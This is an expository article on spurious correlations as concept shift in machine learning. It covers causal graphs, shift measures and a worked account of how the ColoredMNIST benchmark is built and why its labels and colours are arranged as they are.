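# Spurious correlation as concept shift, and the ColoredMNIST dataset

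## Prediction across environments: the background

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between some part of an input and its label that holds in a model's training data but changes elsewhere. A model that relies on such a link can score well in training and fail in use. This can happen through concept shift, a change in the probability of each label given the input. ColoredMNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits whose colours depend on their labels. It is designed to produce this shift, and researchers use it to test methods meant to withstand it.

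The usual example, described in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), is a collection of photographs in which most cows stand on green pasture and most camels in desert. A neural network learns to tell them apart, but then fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach. It had learned to label green backgrounds as cows and beige ones as camels, which worked on nearly every picture in the collection. Suppose the pictures come from two countries, and cows stand on grass in 80% of one country's cow pictures and 90% of the other's. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries, but the difference in its strength is a clue that grass has little to do with being a cow. The background is a spurious feature because its relation to the label varies between countries, whereas the animal's shape is a stable feature, related to the label in the same way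 in every country.

The countries are invented, but a real classifier has failed to recognize a cow on a beach. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image classifier. It labeled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with confidence 0.99, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included "water" and "seashore" and no animal. They then trained a classifier on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. Its error was 19% at camera locations it had seen in training and 41% at new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the errors to 8% and 20%, but the error still more than doubled at new locations, so the scenery was probably not the only cause.

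Newer models have the problem in a milder form. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared how well current recognition models find an object among things it usually appears with (a cow with a bird) and among unusual ones (a cow with a clock). On ordinary photographs, the models scored 5 to 11 percentage points lower with the unusual ones. More training data did not help. A model trained on about two billion captioned images showed a gap of 11.0 points, against 9.5 for a similar model trained on 400 million. The same team also tested computer-generated scenes, where they could pair objects that never appear together in the training photographs. There, people's recall of the main object fell by 1 point and that of one standard classifier fell by 31, which suggests that the unusual pictures are not simply harder to make out.

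### Inputs, labels and environments

In supervised prediction a model receives an input X, such as the pixels of a photograph, and has to guess a label Y, such as "cow". It learns from examples that come with their labels. Behind the examples stands a joint distribution, P(X,Y), which gives the probability of every pairing of an input with a label. It factorizes in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

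In the first version, we draw an input and then a label for it. P(X) describes how often each photograph appears, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each label given the whole photograph. In the second version, we draw the label first and then an input with that label. P(Y) gives the share of photographs that are of cows, and P(X|Y) describes what photographs of cows look like.

Both are always valid as arithmetic, but which one matches how the data came about depends on the problem. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) give credit card fraud as an example where the input determines the label, because the user's behavior determines whether there is fraud. In medical diagnosis, the label usually determines the input, because the disease is the label and it produces the symptoms that make up the input.

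An environment, or domain, is a set of conditions under which people collect data. Each environment has its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (Robey, Pappas and Hassani, 2021) uses hospitals as an example. A model must find tumours in photographs of tissue samples, and each hospital has its own stains and lighting. A year or a country can also be an environment.

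### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

When two environments have different joint distributions, the name for the difference depends on which factor of the distribution changes. The medical examples here come from *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026).

Covariate shift means that P(X) differs between environments while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a model might be trained on younger patients and then used on older ones. The distribution of readings changes, but a given set of readings still implies the same probability of each outcome.

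Label shift means that P(Y) differs between environments while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, a disease may be more common at one hospital than at another but cause the same symptoms at both.

Concept shift means that P(Y|X) differs. Doctors revise a treatment protocol, and patients with identical records now have different outcomes.

The important question for prediction is whether P(Y|X) changes between environments. If it stays the same, a model that has learned it exactly is correct in every environment, and the practical concern is having too few examples of some kinds of input to learn them well. But if P(Y|X) changes, even a model that has learned the training environment perfectly will give wrong answers in the next one, and more data from the training environment will only increase the model's confidence in them.

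The definitions of label shift and concept shift overlap. Suppose 10% of patients at one clinic have flu and 30% at another. At both, 80% of patients with flu have a cough, and so do 20% of the others. This is label shift. But a coughing patient has flu with probability 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%, at the first clinic and 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 63%, at the second. P(Y|X) therefore differs too, so strictly by the definitions this is also concept shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out an exception, which is when the input determines the label with certainty. P(Y|X) is then always zero or one, and a change in how common the labels are does not change it.

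That exception matters for the cows, because anyone who looks at a clear photograph of a cow on a beach can see that it is a cow. P(cow | whole picture) is therefore close to 1 on both sand and grass, while the probability of a cow given the background alone differs between the two countries. So whether a spurious correlation is concept shift depends on how uncertain the label remains given the entire input. This may be why authors classify spurious correlation differently. Robey and colleagues treat it as concept shift. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a change in the proportions of groups, such as waterbirds photographed over land, and defines that change as one that leaves P(Y|X) fixed.

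The vocabulary is inconsistent in other ways too, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues were already calling it a disservice to the field in 2012. They renamed "concept drift" as "concept shift" and restricted it to cases where P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same. For problems where the label produces the input, they required instead that P(X|Y) change while P(Y) stays the same. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) counts any change over time in the joint distribution as concept drift, including a change in P(X) alone. According to Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, some authors use "shift" for an abrupt change and "drift" for a continuous one.

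From here on, "concept shift" means that P(Y|X) differs between environments, where X is the whole input. P(X) may or may not differ too, and the change may be sudden or gradual.

### Training on pooled data, and the worst case

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. A loss function ℓ scores each prediction, for example 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. The risk of a predictor f in environment e is its expected loss there:

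Rᵉ(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with X and Y drawn from environment e

Nobody knows the true distribution, so ERM replaces the expectation with the average loss over the training examples and chooses the f that minimizes this average. If the examples come from several environments, ERM pools them.

The average loss on old examples is a good guide to the loss on new ones if both come independently from the same distribution. Practitioners often ensure this by shuffling all their data before dividing it into training and test sets. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, the handwritten digits from which ColoredMNIST derives. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed them so that the training and test sets would contain similar blends of writers. Mixing makes the test fair in one sense, but it discards the record of what varied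 from writer to writer, and the data a model is later used on has not been shuffled with its training data.

Suppose that in each of the two countries camels stand on sand as often as cows stand on grass, and that both countries supply the same number of pictures. A rule that uses only the background is wrong on 20% of the first country's pictures and 10% of the second's, which is 15% of the pool. Suppose another rule uses only the animal's shape and, because many pictures are blurred, is wrong on 22% of the pictures in every country. Of these two rules, ERM selects the background rule because its error on the pool is lower. In a third country, where the cows stand on beaches and the camels on grass, the background rule is wrong on every picture, while the shape rule is still wrong on 22%.

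Researchers who want predictors that survive the third country therefore set a different goal, which they call domain generalization or out-of-distribution generalization. They look for the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk:

minimize over f the largest Rᵉ(f), for e in the set of all environments

Minimizing the worst error across the training environments is not enough, because the set of all environments includes ones that contributed no training data. In the example, the background rule's worst training error is 20% and the shape rule's is 22%, so this criterion again favors the background rule. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, minimizing the worst training error leads to the same kind of solution as minimizing a weighted average of the training errors, which is ERM with some environments counting for more.

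The worst case must also be taken over a limited set of environments. The thesis *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) considers a task with two labels and a second environment in which the probabilities of the two labels are swapped for every input. If the inputs themselves are equally common in both environments, a predictor with error rate a in the first has error rate 1 − a in the second. Its worst-case error is therefore at least 50%, which random guessing achieves, and no training method can do better without assuming that the environments have something in common. The usual assumption is that some stable feature exists and that the training environments differ enough to reveal which features are spurious.

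### Reading a causal graph

A causal graph represents what the environments share. It has a node for each variable, and an arrow from A to B means that the process behind the data uses A to generate B. Forcing A to a different value while holding everything else fixed would therefore change the probabilities of B's values. A graph of diagnosis has an arrow from disease to symptom but none from symptom to disease, because treating a cough does not cure the flu.

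Missing arrows are as informative as the ones drawn. If A points to both B and C and nothing else connects them, then B and C are correlated, but the correlation disappears once one knows A. If B and C both point to A instead, they are independent, but become dependent once one knows A. For example, rain and a garden sprinkler may be unrelated, but both wet the lawn. Someone who finds the lawn wet and learns that it has not rained can conclude that the sprinkler was on.

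A causal graph can include the environment as a node. Butler and colleagues draw it as a square, and an arrow from the square to a variable means that the variable's distribution, given its other causes, may differ between environments. In their example, a hospital system widens its screening for lung cancer, and doctors find some tumours before the patients have lost much weight. The screening policy is the environment, and its only arrow goes to weight loss. There is no arrow from the policy to smoking, because changing the policy doesn't change people's smoking.

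An intervention replaces one step of the generation and leaves the other steps alone. The example that Arjovsky and colleagues use has three steps, in which σ² is a variance that the environment sets:

- X₁ is random noise with mean 0 and variance σ².
- Y is X₁ plus fresh noise with variance σ².
- X₂ is Y plus fresh noise with variance 1.

The graph is X₁ → Y → X₂, and the task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂. σ² is 10 in the first training environment and 20 in the second. The best linear prediction puts weight 1/(σ² + 1) on X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X₂, so the weight on X₂ is 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. Predicting from X₁ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both. X₁ is therefore the stable feature and X₂ the spurious one, even though Y causes X₂.

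With equal amounts of data from both environments, ERM learns a weight of 0.94 on X₂ and has a mean squared error of 0.94. Using X₁ alone would give an error of 15, so the spurious feature predicts Y far better on the training data. If an intervention on the third step sets X₂ to one million regardless of Y, the first two steps run as before and Y stays within a few units of zero most of the time, but the ERM predictor puts it near 940,000. Because an intervention can make X₂ arbitrarily large, any linear predictor with nonzero weight on X₂ has unbounded worst-case risk. The predictor that copies X₁ and ignores X₂ has finite worst-case risk as long as the variance of the noise in Y is bounded. When interventions on X₁ are also allowed, it is the only linear predictor with this property.

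## How a spurious correlation changes P(Y|X)

In the graph X₁ → Y → X₂, the stable and spurious features are two separate numbers, but in a photograph both are part of one array of pixels. For such inputs, Robey and colleagues drew two causal graphs that differ by a single arrow, one for covariate shift and one for concept shift.

### Two causal graphs

Both graphs start from an underlying input U and its label Y. In the hospital example, U is the tissue and Y is whether it contains a tumour. Nobody observes U directly. The hospital records a picture X, which depends on U and on the environment E, here the hospital's stains and lighting. (Robey and colleagues write X for the underlying input and Xᵉ for the picture.) In both graphs E is independent of U and Y, so knowing the hospital alone doesn't help predict whether a sample is cancerous.

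- Covariate shift: U → X ← E
- Concept shift: U → X ← E, with a further arrow Y → X

In the first graph, a hospital stains healthy and cancerous tissue the same way. In the second, the label also influences the image, as it would if technicians at some hospitals used a darker stain on samples they already knew to be cancerous.

The extra arrow matters for the same reason as in the rain and sprinkler example. Y and E are independent, but both now cause X, so they can become dependent given X. For example, if one hospital darkens only its cancerous samples and another darkens every sample, a dark picture is evidence of cancer only at the first hospital. When Y depends on E given X, P(Y|X) differs between environments, which is concept shift. Robey and colleagues write only that P(Y|X) "can" vary in the second graph.

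Even under the first graph, P(Y|X) can change from one hospital to another. Suppose pale tissue is cancerous 10% of the time and dark tissue 90%. Hospital A's pictures show the true shade, while hospital B's stain makes pale tissue look dark and dark tissue look black. Robey and colleagues require a sample to have the same label probabilities before and after the hospital's transformation, and both hospitals meet that condition. But a dark picture means a 90% chance of cancer at A and a 10% chance at B, so P(Y|X) differs even though the label has no arrow into X. The first graph gives pure covariate shift only if the same picture implies the same label probabilities at every hospital.

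### The odds of a label

To see how much P(Y|X) changes, split the input X into a stable feature S and a spurious feature C. Assume that S and C are independent given Y in every environment, and that P(Y) and P(S|Y) are the same everywhere. Only P(C|Y) varies, so it gets a subscript e for the environment. Bayes' rule gives

P_e(Y=1 | s,c) = P(Y=1) P(s | Y=1) P_e(c | Y=1) / P_e(s,c)

The expression for Y=0 has the same denominator, so dividing one by the other removes it:

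P_e(Y=1 | s,c) / P_e(Y=0 | s,c) = [P(Y=1 | s) / P(Y=0 | s)] × [P_e(c | Y=1) / P_e(c | Y=0)]

The left side is the odds of Y=1 given the whole input. The first factor on the right is the odds given the stable feature alone, which is the same in every environment. The second factor is how much more common this value of C is when Y=1 than when Y=0, and it changes with the environment.

In the cows and camels example, suppose there are equal numbers of each animal. The usual background (grass for cows, sand for camels) appears in 80% of the first country's pictures, 90% of the second's and none of the third's. The pictures are blurred, so 78% of cows and 22% of camels have a cow-like outline. When a cow-like outline appears on sand, the outline alone gives odds of 0.78/0.22, or about 3.5 to 1, in favor of a cow. The sand multiplies these odds by 0.2/0.8 in the first country and by 0.1/0.9 in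 the second, lowering the probability of a cow to 47% and 28%. In the third country only cows stand on sand, so the probability is 100%. The best guess for the same pixels is therefore "camel" in the first two countries and "cow" in the third. ColoredMNIST uses a colour in place of the background, and the same formula gives its label probabilities.

P(X) changes too. A cow-like outline on grass makes up 33% of the first country's pictures, 36% of the second's and 11% of the third's. *GOOD* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for data in the form of networks, defines concept shift strictly, with P(X) held fixed. It then notes that a concept shift cannot be built from a spurious correlation without also changing P(X), but it still calls these cases concept shift.

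Assuming that S and C are independent given Y simplifies the formula, but the argument holds without that assumption. The second factor then becomes P_e(c | s, Y=1) / P_e(c | s, Y=0), the same comparison restricted to inputs that share the stable feature s. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) factors P(Y|X) in nearly this way, with one term each for the core features, the other attributes and how common each label is.

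The stable part of the input can be harder to separate from the spurious part than in the cow example. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang et al., 2021) gives an example in which neither coordinate of the input has a stable relation to the label. A hidden variable Z is a·Y plus noise, where a depends on the environment. The first coordinate is Y − Z plus noise and the second is Y + Z plus noise. For a given Y, they average (1 − a)Y and (1 + a)Y, so the relation of each to the label changes with the environment. Their sum is 2Y plus noise for any a, because Z cancels. If a is 1 in training and −1 in the test, even the exact P(Y|X) from training predicts worse than ignoring the input.

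Some inputs also have a part that depends jointly on the label and the nuisance. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour et al., 2021) gives the example of a model that predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review. If Adam Sandler tends to appear in good comedies and in bad films of other genres, whether his name suggests a high or low rating depends on the genre. The paper also describes how genre and rating can be correlated when neither causes the other. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, horror will be correlated with high ratings in the dataset, and a different threshold would change the correlation.

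The formula depends on whether the label and the environment affect the same part of X, which the second graph doesn't specify. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) draw a more detailed graph in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*. In it, the label affects the image both directly and through the spurious feature, and the environment affects the spurious feature. They acknowledge that a cow does not cause the grass it stands on, but treat the correlation as if it were an effect of the label.

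### Where the two arrows are not enough

Suppose a photographer in the second country uses a filter that tints most pictures yellow, whatever the animal. The animal and the country both still affect the picture, so both arrows remain. But the tint is equally common in pictures of cows and camels, so the second factor is 1 and P(Y|X) is the same in both countries. Yang and colleagues call such attributes benign. A model may still do badly on yellow pictures if its training data included none, but adding examples from the second country would correct that.

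The second factor can differ from 1 without changing P(Y|X), as long as it stays constant. Suppose that 10% of each animal's pictures in one country, and 40% in another, are close-ups that show no background. Among the remaining pictures in both countries, 80% of cows and 20% of camels stand on grass. The share of cows with visible grass behind them falls from 72% to 48%, and the share of camels from 18% to 12%. Grass is four times as common with cows as with camels in both countries, so it is equally good evidence in both and P(Y|X) doesn't change. If there are only two possible backgrounds and the background is informative in either country, any change in P(C|Y) changes the factor for at least one background.

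P(Y|X) also stays the same across countries when S determines the label with certainty, as in the clear photograph of a cow on a beach. As the outline becomes more reliable, the differences between countries shrink. If it identifies the animal correctly 99% of the time, its odds are 99 to 1, and a cow-like outline on sand is a cow with probability 96% in the first country, 92% in the second and 100% in the third. If the outline is never wrong, all three probabilities are 100%. P(Y|C) still changes, since the probability of a cow given grass is 80%, 90% and 0%. The shift is then entirely in P(X), with cows on sand making up 10% of the first country's pictures, 5% of the second's and 50% of the third's.

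*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) tested how much a change in P(Y|X) matters by comparing two versions of ColoredMNIST. In both, the colour matches the label for 90% and 80% of images in the two training environments and for 10% in the test environment. One version has noise-free labels and uses selection to link colour and label. Each digit gets a random colour, and images whose colour matches the label are kept at a different rate from those whose colour doesn't. The digit determines the label, so P(Y|X) is the same in every environment. The other version is the original ColoredMNIST, where the labels are noisy and P(Y|X) changes between environments. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 60,000 images cut ERM's test error from 47% to 8% on the noise-free version, but only from 78% to 72% on the original.

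P(Y|X) can stay the same even when the image does not determine the label with certainty. Suppose a clerk mistypes a quarter of the labels at random. The recorded label is then uncertain even for a perfectly sharp picture, but the background depends on the animal and not on the typing error, so it does not help predict the error. P(Y|X) again does not change. The general condition is that C carries no information about Y once S is known. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) calls stable features "fully informative" when they satisfy this condition. The original ColoredMNIST does not satisfy it, because its colours follow the noisy label and so help to reveal the noise. Ahuja and colleagues expect most datasets labeled by people to satisfy it, except when the object is too blurred for the labeler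 to ignore the background. That expectation depends partly on whether the labels come from the images or the images from the labels, which is in dispute.

Some definitions of a spurious feature include the condition. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) calls a feature spurious only if it carries information about the label that the core feature lacks during training, and stops doing so when the model is in use. By that definition, the grass behind a sharply photographed cow is not spurious, because it adds no information about the label beyond what the cow itself provides.

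Models can learn to rely on a shortcut even when another feature fully determines the label. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 coordinates each. One coordinate was the label itself, written as 1 or −1. Another was a shortcut, ten times as large, whose sign matched the label in 90% of training examples and 10% of test examples. The rest were noise. Because the first coordinate always gave the label, P(Y|X) was the same in both sets, and a model that used only that coordinate would have been right every time. The trained model was 100% accurate on the training set and less than 40% accurate on the test set.

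Of the many solutions that fit the training set perfectly, gradient descent on the usual classification loss leads toward the one with the smallest weights that classify every example correctly by a given margin. Because the shortcut coordinate is so large, a small weight on it is enough for the 900 or so examples where it is right. The model fits the other 100 or so by memorizing their noise, which doesn't help on new examples. Puli and colleagues proved that this happens when there are enough coordinates relative to the number of exceptions to the shortcut. Larger datasets contain more exceptions, so the theorem stops applying to a model with a fixed number of coordinates once it has enough data. This fits with the fall to 8% on noise-free ColoredMNIST. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) had already shown, in theory and experiment, that ERM can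 rely on a spurious feature even when the stable one fully predicts the label.

P(Y|X) changes only if C provides information about the label beyond what S provides, and that additional information differs between environments. A model's dependence on a spurious feature therefore does not prove concept shift, and neither does a causal graph with arrows from the label and the environment into X.

P(Y|X) can also change when no feature is spurious. If P(Y) varies, rather than staying fixed as in the derivation, the odds given S vary with it, just as a coughing patient was more likely to have flu at the clinic where flu was more common. Robey and colleagues exclude such label shift by making E independent of Y. It does not arise in ColoredMNIST because Arjovsky and colleagues gave every environment the same proportions of labels.

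### Correlation shift, subpopulation shift and I(Y;E|X)

Because P(Y|X) can stay fixed while a spurious correlation reverses, many authors define the problem in other terms. A common one is "correlation shift", which Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, contrast with "diversity shift". They consider the features that do not determine the label. Diversity shift comes from features that occur in only one of two environments, such as a drawing style absent from the training set. Correlation shift comes from features that occur in both but have a different relation to the label in each. When C takes separate values, their measure of correlation shift between environments 1 and 2 is

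½ Σ_c √(P₁(c) P₂(c)) Σ_y |P₁(y|c) − P₂(y|c)|

The square root gives less weight to values of C that are rare in either environment. In the cow and camel example, the measure is 0.1 between the first and second countries and 0.8 between the first and third. The measure depends only on the background and the label, so it is the same for blurred and sharp pictures.

Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, define correlation shift as a change in P(C|Y) between environments while P(Y) and P(X|Y,C) stay the same. If a model's outputs are independent of C among inputs with the same label, its risk is the same in every environment that meets this definition. For example, changing the proportions of grass and sand among cows does not affect how often such a model recognizes a cow. This result holds whether or not P(Y|X) changes, but it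 requires specifying C in advance. It also requires a fixed P(Y), since a model that recognizes cows better than camels will make more errors where camels are more common. Veitch and colleagues also fix P(Y) for this reason.

The definitions of correlation shift differ slightly. Li and colleagues count any change in P(C|Y), and describe their definition as consistent with that of Ye and colleagues. But in the example with the close-ups, P(C|Y) changes while P(Y|C) does not, so it is a correlation shift by Li and colleagues' definition and scores zero on Ye and colleagues' measure. A correlation shift can also be a covariate shift, as when the link between animals and backgrounds is reversed and the pictures are sharp. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) could suggest that the two are opposites, because it pairs correlation shift with diversity shift and describes diversity shift as a generalization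 of covariate shift.

Subpopulation shift describes the change as a new mixture of groups, here cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. These groups make up 40%, 10%, 10% and 40% of the pictures in the first country, and 0%, 50%, 50% and 0% in the third. The distribution of pictures within each group stays the same. Yang and colleagues use this description because it also covers rare labels and rare attributes, and because it makes the worst case measurable. The average error on a mixture cannot exceed the error on the group with the highest error, so the worst possible mixture consists of that group alone.

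Group sizes also show that a group is rare, and P(Y|X) does not. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pictured over land or water, the smallest of the four groups has 56 of the 4,795 training images. A model can do badly on a group that small even if the bird alone determines the label. But group proportions don't show whether the best prediction for a given picture has changed, because they are the same for blurred and sharp pictures. Liu and colleagues define subpopulation shift with P(Y|X) fixed, and Gui and colleagues classify it as covariate shift. Both are right only about the sharp pictures. Usage also varies; *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) uses "subpopulation shift" for a change in P(Y).

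A third approach measures the change in P(Y|X) directly. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, use mutual information, the average number of bits that one variable reveals about another. With E recording which environment an example came from, the total shift divides exactly into two parts:

I(X,Y;E) = I(X;E) + I(Y;E|X)

The first part is covariate shift, the information, in bits, that the input alone gives about the environment. The second is concept shift, the additional information that the label gives once the input is known. Concept shift is zero exactly when P(Y|X) is the same in every environment. The table shows the results of the formula for equal numbers of pictures from the first and third countries, with the measure of Ye and colleagues for comparison.

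| How often the outline identifies the animal | Total shift (bits) | Covariate shift, I(X;E) | Concept shift, I(Y;E\|X) | Correlation shift (Ye and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.8 |
| 99% | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.8 |

The total shift is the same in every row because the backgrounds change in the same way. Sharper pictures only move the shift from P(Y|X) to P(X). Concept shift is therefore a matter of degree, and it cannot exceed the uncertainty about the label given S, which is 0.76 bits in the first row and 0.08 bits in the second.

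Federici and colleagues also proved that concept shift sets a minimum for any model's combined training and test error. They measure error in bits, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities and the true ones. With equal amounts of training and test data, the two errors add up to at least twice I(Y;E|X). In the first row this minimum is 0.92 bits, so a model that matches the first country perfectly has an error of at least 0.92 bits in the third. In the last row the minimum is zero, and a perfect model for both countries exists. A perfect model also existed in the linear experiment of Puli and colleagues, but training did not find it.

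An advantage of I(Y;E|X) is that it can be defined without dividing the input into stable and spurious features. But a change in P(Y) and a reversed background can both raise it, so its value alone does not identify the cause. For data in which the label also affects which examples enter the training set, Federici and colleagues derive a bound with a separate term, I(Y;E), for the change in P(Y). Several methods in the survey by Liu and colleagues minimize I(Y;E|Φ(X)), where Φ(X) is a representation that the model learns from the input. They aim for a Φ that discards enough of the background to make P(Y|Φ(X)) the same in every environment, even though P(Y|X) is not.

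## How ColoredMNIST is built

Nobody knows the exact label probabilities for photographs of cows, so it is hard to say how far a model's predictions are from the best possible ones. ColoredMNIST avoids this problem because Arjovsky and colleagues chose all the probabilities themselves. They started with MNIST's grey images of the digits 0 to 9 and replaced the task of naming the digit with a choice between two labels. They then made three environments, two for training and one for testing, and put each image through four steps:

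1. Give the image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label Y, which the model has to predict.
3. Copy Y to get a colour value, and flip the copy with probability p. This colour flip rate is 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test.
4. Colour the digit red if the colour value is 1 and green if it is 0.

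For example, a handwritten 7 has the preliminary label 1. If the second step flips the label, Y is 0. If the colour value is not flipped afterwards, the model receives a green 7 whose correct label is 0, so the colour predicts the label correctly here and the digit does not.

The colour is also very easy to detect. Each image has a red channel and a green channel, and the digit appears in only one of them. A single bright pixel is therefore enough to tell red from green, while recognizing a digit takes many pixels.

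### What each image implies about its label

The color depends on the digit only through Y, so the odds formula for stable and spurious features applies. A digit from 5 to 9 has label 1 with probability 0.75, so its shape alone gives odds of 3 to 1 for label 1. Red multiplies these odds by (1 − p)/p, and green multiplies them by p/(1 − p). In the first training environment, where p = 0.2, a red 7 has odds of 3 × 0.8/0.2, or 12 to 1, a probability of 0.923. A green 7 has odds of 3 × 0.2/0.8, or 0.75 to 1, a probability of 0.429.

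In the table, the colour rule predicts 1 for every red image and 0 for every green one. The shape rule predicts 1 for the digits 5 to 9 and 0 for the rest.

| | Training, p = 0.2 | Training, p = 0.1 | Test, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(Y=1) for a red digit from 5 to 9 | 0.923 | 0.964 | 0.25 |
| P(Y=1) for a green digit from 5 to 9 | 0.429 | 0.25 | 0.964 |
| Accuracy of the colour rule | 80% | 90% | 10% |
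| Accuracy of the shape rule | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Highest possible accuracy if p is known | 80% | 90% | 90% |

The same values apply to the digits 0 to 4 with the colors and labels swapped, so a green 3 is as likely to have label 0 as a red 7 is to have label 1. The probabilities do not depend on how many images there are of each digit, because the label noise is the same for every digit.

P(Y|X) changes between training and test. A red 7 almost certainly has label 1 in training and probably has label 0 in the test environment. A green 7 is more likely to have label 0 in both training environments, even though its shape suggests 1. When shape and colour disagree in training, colour is the better guide to the label. A model with the exact training probabilities would therefore predict the same labels as one that used only colour, and the digit would affect only its confidence.

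Pooling the training data does not help. If the pool contains equal numbers of images from both environments, the colour disagrees with the label on 15% of them. A red 7 in the pool has label 1 with probability 0.944, and a green 7 with probability 0.346. The best rule for the pool is still the colour rule, which is right on 85% of the pooled images and 10% of the test images.

P(X) also changes, because shape and colour indicate the same label on 65% of images in the first training environment, 70% in the second and 30% in the test environment. But most of the change is in P(Y|X). By Federici and colleagues' measure, the total shift between the pooled training data and an equal amount of test data is 0.46 bits, of which 0.35 bits are concept shift.

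### The 75% ceiling

The shape rule is right 75% of the time because the noise flips a quarter of the labels and nothing in the digit shows which ones. Arjovsky and colleagues list 75% as the accuracy of a hypothetical optimal invariant model in both training and test.

A model can score above 75% in the test, but it cannot guarantee more than 75% across environments. A rule that predicts 0 for red and 1 for green scores 90% in the test but only 10% in the second training environment, and every predictor faces a similar trade-off. The flip rate p only sets the proportions of images whose colour does and does not match the label, so a fixed predictor's accuracy is a linear function of p. The average of its accuracies at p = 0.1 (the second training environment) and p = 0.9 (the test) therefore equals its accuracy at p = 0.5. At p = 0.5, colour gives no information about the label and no predictor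 can exceed 75%, so no predictor can exceed 75% in both the second training environment and the test.

This gives a quick check on published results. Apart from sampling error, a model that scores above 75% in the test environment must score below 75% in the second training environment. Ordinary training would not favor such a model, so a test score above 75% would suggest that information from the test environment influenced the choice of model.

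### Why the labels are noisy

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted the label to correlate more strongly with the colour than with the digit, so that any method that only minimizes training error would tend to use the colour. Without label noise, the digit's shape would predict the label correctly on every image and the colour on 80% or 90% of them, so there would be little reason to prefer the colour.

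The label noise also makes P(Y|X) change. The next table repeats the calculation for a digit from 5 to 9 with 0% and 10% noise.

| Label noise | Colour | Training, p = 0.2 | Training, p = 0.1 | Test, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Red | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| None | Green | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | Red | 0.973 | 0.988 | 0.5 |
| 10% | Green | 0.692 | 0.5 | 0.988 |

Without label noise, the image determines the label, as in the sharp photographs of cows. The colour rule still scores 80%, 90% and 10%, but P(Y|X) no longer changes, so the whole shift of 0.46 bits is in P(X).

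With 10% label noise, P(Y|X) still changes, but no image has a best guess that goes against its digit. At worst, the two labels are equally likely. A model that knew the training probabilities could therefore follow the shape for every image without losing accuracy. The best guess depends on the colour only when the label noise is higher than the colour flip rate. At 25%, the noise is higher than both training flip rates.

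The order of the steps matters as much as the amount of noise. If the colour were copied from the preliminary label instead of Y, the label flips would be random noise unrelated to colour, and P(Y|X) would not change between environments. The colour rule would then score 65% and 70% in the two training environments and 30% in the test environment, so it would predict Y less accurately than shape does, even in training.

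### Why there are two training environments, and why the test reverses the colours

A learner could not tell from a single training environment which feature is spurious. If all the training images came from one environment with a flip rate of 0.15, the colour would match the label 85% of the time and the shape 75%, but the same data could arise if colour were the stable feature. With two environments, the learner can see that the colour's accuracy changes from 80% to 90% while the shape's stays at 75%.

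The environments have to differ in the right way. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that two random subsets of one dataset follow the same distribution, so splitting the pool at random would give each half a flip rate of 0.15. Splitting by an arbitrary variable makes the environments differ, but it can also introduce new spurious correlations and destroy the stable relation.

The concept shift between the two training environments is small, about 0.012 bits, compared with 0.35 bits between the pooled training data and the test data. Nor does it suggest that the correlation between colour and label will reverse. Someone who saw the colour's accuracy rise from 80% to 90% might expect 95% next. A method for finding an invariant predictor has to treat any variation in the colour's relation to the label, in either direction, as a reason to discard the colour.

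The reversal makes reliance on colour easy to measure. At a test flip rate of 0.15, a model that used only colour would score higher than one that used only shape. At 0.5, the colour-only model would score 50%, the same as guessing. At 0.9, it scores 10%, far below chance. The reversal also makes partial reliance easier to detect. A model that follows colour on a random fifth of the images and shape on the rest would score 70% at a flip rate of 0.5, but 62% at 0.9.

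Because the digit shapes and P(Y) are the same in every environment, several kinds of method could solve the problem. Arjovsky and colleagues note that matching the distribution of a model's features among images with the same label could in principle work as well as their own method. This approach would fail if the mix of digits also varied between environments.

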